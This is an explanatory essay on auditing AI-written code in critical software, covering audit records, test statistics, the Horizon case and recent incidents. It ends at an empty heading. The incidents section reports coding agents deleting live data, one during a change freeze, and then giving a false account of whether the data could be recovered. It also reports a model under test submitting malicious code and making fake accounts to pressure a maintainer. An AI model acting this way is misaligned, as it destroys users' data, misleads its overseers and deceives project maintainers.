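# Auditing AI-written code and automated tests in critical software

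## What critical software is and how AI now writes and tests it

Critical software is software whose failure can injure people, interrupt an essential service or expose personal data. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it and its tests, so an auditor could ask the author why a line was there. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and code on request, now write a large share of new software and many of its tests. A model retains nothing about an earlier edit except what a tool has stored. An audit, in which someone other than the software's producer checks specified claims about it, therefore depends on records made during the work.

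One kind of harm is physical damage or the loss of a service. If the program that controls a water network's pumps and valves fails, a main can burst and a district can lose its supply. The other is the exposure of personal data. If a hospital's appointment website doesn't check who is requesting a record, one patient can read another's. People notice a burst main within minutes, but the data leak can last for months while the website books appointments correctly and passes tests that check only booking.

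The US government's official definition of critical software sorts programs by the power they hold inside a computer system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in June 2021, after an executive order on cybersecurity. As quoted by JD Supra, a legal news service, it counts software as critical if it has, "or has direct software dependencies upon", a component with at least one of several technical attributes, such as running with elevated privileges on a computer. This suits a department taking stock of the software it runs, and NIST's *Critical Software Definition* (2021) limits the definition to the government's management of its own software. Sorting by harm is more useful for deciding how much evidence a program needs, but the clause about dependencies still applies. A valve controller may rely on a small library, a ready-made piece of code, to read its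 pressure sensor. If the library misreads the sensor, the valve stays open however good the rest of the program is.

### How much code AI writes

Most of the firm numbers come from AI companies. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic's staff and agents merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to an Anthropic analysis of how people use its coding tool.

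The meaning of the 90% is less clear. As Montoro points out, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and gives no figure for how much of the code goes live without human retouching. If a contribution is one proposed change, a corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new billing system. Output per engineer is just as hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the prospectus puts the daily average for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Growth over the summer probably explains some of that gap, and a few heavy users of agents may explain more of it by raising the average far above the typical engineer's output.

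No operator of water, power, rail or hospital systems appears to have published a comparable figure for the share of its code written by AI. Banks come closest, but their disclosures cover who may use the tools. Goldman Sachs first encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications and has now restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers. AI tools are therefore plainly in use where personal data and essential services are at stake, but nobody outside these firms can say how much of the running code came from a model. An AI laboratory's figure is a poor guide to the share at a waterworks, where the control code may change a few times a year.

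### From a requirement to a commit

Suppose a water company wants a valve to close when the pressure in a pipe is 6.0 bar or more (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level). An engineer asks a coding agent to program this rule. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands to complete a task. The agent writes the code for the rule and then the tests for it.

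The requirement is a sentence in a specification or a ticket, and the company's ticketing system records who wrote it and when. Few companies write down the reasoning. The 6.0 bar limit may be a safety margin someone chose for a pipe that can take 8 bar, or it may be a previous supplier's default. The requirement also leaves open what the valve does when the sensor sends no reading, whether one high reading is enough to close it, and at what pressure it opens again. The program has to handle all of these cases. If no person decides how, the agent decides when it writes the code, and nothing marks those lines as decisions.

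The next step is the prompt, the instruction that the engineer types. Engineers paraphrase, and one who types "shut the valve above 6 bar" has already changed the requirement, because the instruction no longer covers a pressure of exactly 6.0 bar. By default the prompt is not saved with the code, and it may not even be written in a programming tool. The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses Claude Tag, which takes requests in the workplace chat program Slack. Willison reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that by July 2026 Claude Tag was landing 65% of the team's product engineering changes. A prompt sent in Slack lasts as long as the company keeps its chat history.

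The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs the model's commands and can record them. For the valve, the model might request a list of the project's files, open the one that reads the pressure sensor and propose an edit. The harness makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the output, and the model tries again if something failed. The session log is the stored sequence of prompts, replies, commands and results, and it holds more than any other record on the path. An auditor can use it to see which files the model read, which attempts it abandoned, and whether it changed the code to pass a test or edited the test to match the code. The log usually stays on the engineer's machine or with the tool's vendor, and it disappears when a retention period ends or the engineer gets a new laptop.

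What comes out of the session is source code, the text in a programming language that people and models read and edit. In the language C the rule takes three lines:

```c
bool must_close(double pressure_bar) {
    return pressure_bar >= 6.0;
}
```

The agent also writes unit tests for the function. Each is a short program that runs one small part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The function should return false at 5.0 bar and true at 7.0 bar, but tests at these two values also pass if the agent writes `>` in place of `>=`. Only a test at exactly 6.0 bar separates the two versions. With a sensor that reports to one decimal place, the faulty rule leaves the valve open until the reading is 6.1. An agent prompted with "above 6 bar" could well write the faulty rule together with a test that expects the valve to stay open at 6.0, in which case all the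 tests would pass.

The engineer, or the agent itself, saves the work with version control, a system (usually Git) that stores the successive states of the source code. A commit is one saved set of changes, with a name, a time, a short message and an identifier that Git computes from the contents. It is the best-kept record in the process, because altering the files later produces a different identifier. The name is less reliable, because Git takes it from the settings on the machine that makes the commit, so code from a model can carry the engineer's name alone.

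That may be what the employer wants. Deutsche Bank holds its developers responsible for the code they commit, as PYMNTS notes, and the engineer's name serves that purpose. But it doesn't help someone who discovers a year later that a particular model tends to mishandle boundary values and wants a list of the lines it wrote. That person also can't tell from the commit whether the `>` in the valve rule came from the engineer's paraphrase or from the model.

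### From a pull request to a working valve

A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared main version of the code. Its page shows colleagues the changed lines and keeps their comments and approvals. Many teams combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, so the main history doesn't show the order in which the agent wrote the rule and the tests.

Some projects require evidence before a pull request is opened. InfoQ (2026) described how Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, uses a bot that reproduces every reported issue and opens a pull request only once a new test fails on the previous version and passes on the corrected one. At Anthropic, "change requests" in an in-house review system had almost fully replaced pull requests by mid-July, according to a chart of the company's merges that Willison reproduced in *Redesigning source control at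 Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also built its own version control, so an outside auditor who knows the standard tools would still have to learn the company's before reading any changes.

Opening the pull request normally starts the test pipeline, also called continuous integration (CI). These automated steps build the changed program, run its tests and determine whether the change may proceed. During the build, a compiler translates the source code into the machine instructions that the valve's controller executes. By default the pipeline logs which commit it started from and whether the build succeeded, but it often does not log the exact version of the compiler or of every library that the build downloaded. Without those details, it is hard to show later that the instructions in the controller came from the three lines above.

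The pipeline then runs the tests and stores the results, with a log that many hosting services delete after some weeks or months. A test that never ran records no failure, so a report that lists only failures looks normal even when tests are being skipped. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recounts getting a message from a colleague at ten in the evening that roughly 44 tests on a new service were not running. A person had noticed the gap, many hours after it opened. Claude traced it to a feature flag, a switch that changes how a program behaves without a new release, which someone had turned on that morning. The colleague turned the flag off, and Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping the tests were gone.

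Teams may also skip tests as a matter of policy. Large projects often run only the tests that a change could affect, because running all of them every time costs too much, and agents add to that cost. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months and that its engineers patched their test-selection service three times before they found a sustainable solution. At the water company, a selection service that missed the link between the sensor library and the closing rule would let a change to the library through without running the valve's tests, and the pipeline would still report a pass. To judge how far to trust that pass, an auditor needs lists of the tests that ran and the tests that existed, but pipelines do not always keep the second list.

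Code is reviewed before it is merged. At Anthropic, every pull request has a named human owner and every change needs approval, according to *Claude on call*. An approval records who gave it and when, but not whether the reviewer studied each line or only glanced at the page. This matters because of the volume of changes. Spending ten minutes reading each of 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours, the full working day of 625 people.

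Automated reviewers can take on some of that reading. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request on the Claude Code team that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, faster than any human reviewer could work. The team also said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, roughly 90% of which Claude writes. In such a project, engineers usually can't explain why a line is written as it is, and the review comments and session log may be the only record of the reason.

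Deployment puts the compiled program onto the machine that will run it. The deployment tool records the version, the time and the account that ordered the deployment. For a valve controller, this record may be missing, because a technician may load the program from a laptop on site, outside the pipeline. Changes made after release are even more likely to go unrecorded. If the programmers moved the limit from the source code to a settings table, an operator tired of false alarms could raise it to 6.5 without a commit, a test or a review. An auditor who read the source code would then be checking a limit that the controller no longer uses.

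## Does trust in critical software require that it can be audited?

Lost session logs and unrecorded settings matter only if trust in software requires that someone can check them. Modest reliability claims do not require this. A company that wants its booking page to fail less than once in ten thousand hours can run the page for a few years, or many copies for a few days, and count the failures. Critical software often has to meet claims too strict to check this way, so people outside the firm that produced it need evidence about the code itself, in a form the firm cannot change without being noticed.

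### Four properties that can come apart

Transparency means disclosing information about how software works or how its makers produced it. Auditability means that someone other than the producer can check specified claims about the software against evidence the producer could not freely rewrite. Software is explainable if a person can give a correct account of why it produced a particular result. It is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do, whether or not anyone can tell that it does.

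Each of these can occur without the other three. Suppose the supplier of the water company's valve controller publishes all 300,000 lines of its source code, but the code is too tangled for anyone to follow, it contains a wrong comparison, and no record links it to the program installed in the controllers. The supplier has been transparent but has achieved none of the other three. Now suppose a rival publishes nothing. Its rule is three lines long, and its engineers could explain every movement of the valve, but one of them typed 16.0 instead of 6.0. That software is explainable but dangerous, and nobody outside the firm can discover the danger.

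Cryptography can make a system auditable without revealing how it works. For example, a hospital could rank patients for surgery with a neural network that no one can explain. It could first publish a sealed digital fingerprint of the network, then give each patient a mathematical proof that the same network set their place in the queue. Patients could check the proof without learning anything about the network, but the network might still rank them badly.

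Software that is trustworthy but can't be audited is probably the most common of these cases. Suppose a coding agent writes a faultless pump controller, but the session log expires and the source code is lost when the supplier goes bankrupt. If the controller then works for twenty years, anyone who trusted it turned out to be right, even though they had no good reason to be confident.

### The argument

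The case for auditability concerns that last gap, between software that deserves trust and people who have grounds for trusting it. It has four premises:

1. Serious faults can stay invisible in normal use.
2. Testing from outside cannot show very low failure rates.
3. Trust must therefore rest on evidence about the code and about how its makers produced it.
4. Evidence that only the producer can check does not justify anyone else's trust.

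If all four premises hold, people who did not produce a piece of critical software have good grounds to trust it only when someone independent of the producer can check the evidence. Some of the premises are stronger than others.

### Faults that normal use does not reveal

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts web traffic. Hundreds of thousands of servers relied on it when a flaw called Heartbleed entered its code in 2011. The flaw let anyone read fragments of a server's memory by sending it a malformed message. Ordinary visitors never sent such messages, so the servers seemed to work properly. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* points out that nobody identified the flaw until 2014, even though the source code was public and many businesses had strong reasons to want it secure.

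Accidental failures can stay hidden for even longer. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A single user can ignore such a fault, but across 5,000 installations it causes an error about once a year. Probably no user sees it twice, so each occurrence looks like a glitch.

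The premise is only that serious faults *can* stay invisible, and these cases establish that. They do not show how common such faults are in AI-written code. Many faults are obvious, like the burst main, and normal use is enough to detect them.

### What a clean test can show

Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate because its inputs vary by chance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, models a control program that runs repeatedly on fresh inputs, each with the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. If the program handles *K* inputs an hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt). For small *p*, this is very nearly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

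Now suppose that a test of *t* hours produces no failures. A high failure rate would have made such a clean run unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left standing satisfies

e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years. The table gives the same calculation for less demanding claims.

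| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The best-known requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners is a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, which is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini note that, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves a chance of about one in ten that such a failure happens at least once, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

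Butler and Finelli instead calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait 10 billion hours on average, or 1,141,550 years. Running ten thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that tests could rarely use more than ten.

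Littlewood and Strigini reached the same impasse using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance that it survives another *t* hours at t₀/(t₀ + *t*). Setting *t* equal to t₀ gives one half, so after a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should give the program only an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and the same holds for a billion.

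Counting the improvement from fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem, because testers find the frequent faults early and later repairs improve reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend of one experimental program until it met the airliner requirement. Testers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

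Faster testing works better, at least for software that seldom has to act. If the valve rule is an emergency shut-off, testers need to know how likely it is to fail when a pressure surge arrives, and they can simulate surges. The same bound applies to surges as to hours, so 30,000 simulated surges without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 surges. At one surge a second, the test takes a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for very slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, but they thought flight controls and most other real-time systems didn't qualify.

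Cheap computing has since widened the exception. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed, 20 years on, that emulators now make very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the testing equipment and the test oracle, the part of a test that defines the right result, are correct. If the oracle wrongly requires the valve to stay open at exactly 6.0 bar, software with the same mistake will pass even a billion simulated surges.

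A large user base can also supply the hours. A million phones running the same library accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the software is already in use by then, and the hours are evidence of reliability only if users recognise failures and report them.

All these calculations also make two assumptions that are a particular problem for AI-written software that holds personal data. The first is that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. A hospital website could serve patients for a thousand years without showing anyone the wrong record, and still expose the whole database to an attacker who edits the address of a page. The second is that the program stays the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures. A service that coding agents change several times a day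 never runs unchanged for that long.

Trust therefore requires that software can be audited when the claimed failure rate is very low, when deliberate attacks are a concern, or when the code changes constantly, but not when the claim is modest and the program is stable. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that other writers credited them with a fixed limit on the failure rate that testing can demonstrate, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had proposed no such limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do.

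### What evidence about the code adds

Testing the valve function at 5.0 and 7.0 bar shows only what it does at those two pressures. Engineers who test a bridge with loads of ten and twenty tonnes can be fairly sure how it will behave under fifteen, but software has no such continuity. According to Balkinization's *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), observing how a program handles particular inputs supports a general conclusion only for someone who knows its internal structure. An auditor who reads the one line containing `>= 6.0` can determine the function's behaviour at every pressure, provided that the compiler and the rest of the program work correctly.

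Most programs are too large for that. Confidence must then come from indirect evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini were as sceptical about this as about testing. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* past projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. A team that switches to a new language model has arguably changed its method, so its count of successes would restart at zero.

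Mathematical proof does better, but it applies to a formal description of the product, which can leave out something about the real world. Combining tests, track record and proof raises confidence, though not dramatically, in Littlewood and Strigini's judgement. They added in 2011 that the profession had collected little hard evidence on which practices work. For instance, nobody was counting how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

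So the third premise needs weakening. Very strict claims require evidence about the code, because testing alone cannot support them, but even that evidence may not be sufficient. Sometimes the better response is to rely less on the software. If the water company fits a mechanical relief valve that opens at 7 bar whatever the controller does, it can tolerate an occasional controller failure. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice they had to add separate safety mechanisms. Personal data is harder to protect in this way. A hospital can make its database refuse requests that the website should have blocked, but that second check is also software, and no mechanical device can undo a leak.

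When designers do need evidence about the code, they have to plan for it. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed for it from the start. After a release, an auditor can still read the source code but cannot recreate a session log that no one kept.

### Who has to be able to check

People often trust a producer's word, and they are often right to. A firm that would lose its business after one serious failure has a reason to be careful, and its customers can take that into account. This is a real objection to the fourth premise, but it is strongest when the producer suffers for its own mistakes and weak when they harm someone else, such as a patient whose record leaks and who never finds out where the leak began.

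The premise does not require that everyone be able to check the software, or that anything be published. Airline passengers do not inspect the code themselves, but rely on regulators who are independent of the manufacturer. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. Their examples are decisions about people, such as tax audits and the US visa lottery, but most of their reasoning also applies to pumps and patient records.

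They argue that disclosure is not enough, partly because laypeople cannot read code and experts often cannot predict what it will do. If a system learns from data, the published code may contain only the learning method and not the rule the system learned. Even when the rule is clear, people are left wondering whether the operator applied it in their case. This worry is especially strong with software, because it is very hard to tell from outside which program a computer is running. A compiler can even insert behaviour that appears nowhere in the source code, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984.

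It is unnecessary because cryptography offers other ways of checking. The operator combines its decision rule with a secret random number, computes a short fingerprint of the two, and publishes the fingerprint, called a commitment, before making any decisions. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the rule, and the operator cannot later find a different rule that matches it. If a dispute arises, the operator can show the rule and the number to a judge or inspector, who recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. Alternatively, the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule produces the disputed decision from the given input, without revealing the rule. The hospital queue described earlier would work this way.

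Such a proof establishes that the operator followed one announced rule consistently, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. A valve controller that faithfully applies a limit of 16.0 bar would pass. Their argument therefore refutes the idea that publishing code is enough, but it supports auditability, because a commitment is evidence that a producer cannot freely rewrite. In practice, efforts to make AI systems transparent have also since shifted away from disclosing their source code and data, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem*.

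Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a broader objection in 2018, that people tend to assume wrongly that seeing a system is enough to understand it and that understanding it is enough to govern it. Asking for checks on specified claims partly addresses the first problem, because it gives the auditor a definite question to answer, such as whether one patient can open another's record. It doesn't address the second, because an auditor who finds a fault may have no power to stop the release and no way to reach anyone who does. Auditability is therefore at most a precondition for holding a producer to account.

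Another objection is that disclosure helps attackers. Kroll and colleagues accept a version of it, since tax cheats could exploit a published audit rule. A map of a water company's control network would similarly help a saboteur. These are reasons not to publish, but a regulator can still inspect code in confidence, although the public must then trust the regulator. Secrecy also hides faults from people who would have reported them. Even so, publishing code doesn't guarantee that faults are found quickly, since the Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed in public code for more than two years.

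Auditors of human-written code never needed a record of the programmer's reasoning. They checked designs, tests and reviews, and they could question the programmer. When a model writes the code, they have to rely on the session log instead of the author's answers. Defenders of AI sometimes argue that nobody recorded human programmers' reasoning either. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the investor Vijay Pande, who describes human intelligence as a black box that has always been with us, and objects to transparency rules for AI that nobody would impose on people. That is a fair objection to anyone who demands a full account of a model's reasoning but accepts unexplained code from a person. The Niskanen Center still allows that important decisions made by complex algorithms may call for error analysis or proof of procedural regularity. Kroll (2018), in *The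 fallacy of inscrutability*, went further and denied that software is a black box in any deep sense, since people can in principle understand it.

The most practical alternative to auditing software is to hold companies responsible for its results. New (2018) took this view in an opinion piece, warning that compulsory disclosure of source code would do more harm than good. The approach suits harms that everyone can see and trace. It is much weaker when the outcome itself is in dispute, and a British scandal shows how serious the consequences can be.

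### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon was the accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office installed in its branches. When Horizon's figures showed more money than a branch held, the Post Office treated the gap as a debt owed by the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often as a crime. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the preceding 11 years. The software was faulty, and Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk in May 2024.

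Unlike Heartbleed, the faults in Horizon had visible effects. They repeatedly made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office classified these shortfalls as theft. This shows a weakness in any argument that software can be trusted because it has been used for a long time. Thousands of branches ran Horizon for years, and an analyst who counted only the failures that the Post Office acknowledged would have concluded that the system was extremely reliable. Holding people responsible for outcomes did not help either, because the courts held the wrong people responsible.

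The law made it hard for defendants to correct this. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the contents. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which the ministry paraphrases as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show that it is not.

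Under the presumption, a defendant who shows that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden back to the party relying on it. But showing this requires error logs, records of known faults or access to the code, and an accused subpostmaster had none of these. Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords in February 2026 that a lone defendant cannot take on the corporation, "let alone look in the black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The presumption let the Post Office rely on evidence that only it and its supplier could check, which the fourth premise rules out.

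Restoring the old rule would have drawbacks. The Ministry of Justice notes that an unchanged section 69 could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts, and that courts use computer evidence in large numbers of driving cases. Its call for evidence proposed a narrower reform that would cover only material generated by software, including AI output. This would include accounting systems and automated reports built from the handheld devices on which hospital staff record their dealings with patients, but not breathalyser readings or photographs.

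The presumption still appears to be law in late 2026. The call for evidence closed in April 2025. Early in 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. Chakrabarti's February amendment would have reinstated section 69, but she withdrew it. In March she proposed instead that contested computer evidence be admissible only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew that too, after the minister responsible for the bill indicated a preference for acting through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work.

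During the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited comparisons the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. According to Parallel Parliament's record, he said that the criminal courts in these countries continue to function.

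Little has happened since. Ten days after the debate, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) had no item on computer evidence, and the chair expected other reforms to occupy the committee for some months. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly in force from October, did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence. By September the Starmer government, which had asked for responses, had ended, and the ministry still promised on its page to publish a summary of them "in due course".

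Before Horizon, some Post Office branches kept their accounts with a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks and also produced false figures. When Lord Beamish and other campaigners first raised the problem, the Post Office said it had no information about the program, so they had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward. Beamish told the Lords in March, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, that the first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

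## What has gone wrong with AI-written code in infrastructure and personal-data systems

No public investigation appears to have traced a failure at a water company, a power grid or a hospital to AI-written code. The documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 come mostly from start-ups and technology companies. In one, AI-written software left private messages open to anyone. In others, a coding agent deleted live data or an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice. In those cases, an auditor who read only the finished source code might have found nothing wrong.

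### The deleted Replit database

Replit sells a coding agent and hosts the software that customers build with it. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a freeze on all changes. The agent could still delete the data, so the freeze was evidently an instruction to the model rather than a limit on its access.

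When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at some empty query results and run commands without permission. It also told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the project back to an earlier state. He recovered the data himself and concluded that the agent had been wrong. The agent's account of its own actions deserves little more trust, because a model asked to explain an action generates new text that may not match the commands it ran, and only a log can show what those commands were.

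Replit, as the host, is most likely to hold that log. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. He also announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The public account still rests mostly on Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature that lists "AI conversation context" among the things it reverts, so a user who restores a database this way could destroy evidence by losing the conversation that led to the deletion.

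### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, went down in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. One of the four said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Decoder says the newspaper also reported that the agent had deleted and recreated the system.

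Amazon blamed "user error" in the form of a misconfigured access role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The two accounts are compatible, because a role with too much access would have made the deletion possible and the agent could still have carried it out. The session log would probably show whether it did, but Amazon never released the log or its internal report. It did make peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought a second person might have helped.

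The Financial Times described a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false" on its website, but The Decoder reports a narrower denial, in which the company said only that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week. One lasted six hours and locked customers out of the checkout and their account details. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times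 had seen both versions of the note.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. But its reply covers outages "over the course of a week", while the note, according to Roytburg, described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, so the two accounts could both be accurate.

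The line may have been deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell which, because the only evidence is a document that Amazon was free to rewrite.

### The exposed Moltbook database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and chat. Its founder said that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and that AI built the site from his design. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found that they could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million access tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other companies' services.

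Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service, and sent every visitor's browser a key to the database. Sending the key is normal, but Supabase expects the site's owner to add rules, known as row level security, that determine what someone with the key can see or change. Moltbook had no such rules. Posting and voting worked, so ordinary use would not have revealed the fault.

The immediate cause is clearer here than at Replit or Amazon, since anyone with a browser could test it. Wiz sent a request that a protected database would have refused or answered with an empty list, and received login credentials instead. The first fix closed the tables that Wiz had reported, but the researchers then found that strangers could still edit posts, and later found more open tables. Wiz's published timeline shows that the last fix came a little over three hours after it first wrote to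 Moltbook.

Outsiders can't tell why the rules were missing. The model may never have written them, or it may have proposed them and the founder may have skipped that step. The session logs would probably show which happened. Better defaults in coding tools would help prevent a repeat if the model left the rules out, but a founder who skipped the rules might have bypassed those defaults too.

### Malicious code from a model under test

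AI-written code can be malicious as well as careless. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model also created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. Such accounts could mislead a maintainer who judges a contribution partly by how many people support it. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary coding sessions. The institute reported no resulting harm.

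### The outages of November 2026

The largest failures of 2026 may have had little to do with AI-written code. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Within a few days, email failed for millions of Microsoft users, several big banks had outages, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

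*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three people familiar with private talks in Congress, that bank executives and the NSA had blamed US outages on hurried patches for security flaws found by AI models. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports the same explanation for the NSA and bank outages from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team. The explanation is plausible given the volume of patches. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, against about 170 a year earlier, and an official at the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. On this account AI found the flaws, but it is unclear whether people or models wrote the patches.

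The FAA ruled out its new AI system as the cause of November's nationwide ground stop (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Sources quoted in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. In December, the head of the FAA told Congress that a contractor trying to solve a network problem had accidentally triggered the ground stop (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

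Microsoft traced its outage to a faulty fix it had shipped in July, and said AI agents were not involved. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, notes that the bug had been running worldwide for over three months, and that servers locked up only under a certain type of load. Woodruff believes the denials and finds them worrying, because established methods of design, review and testing had let these failures through before AI agents added more code to check.

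### Why incidents do not give a fault rate

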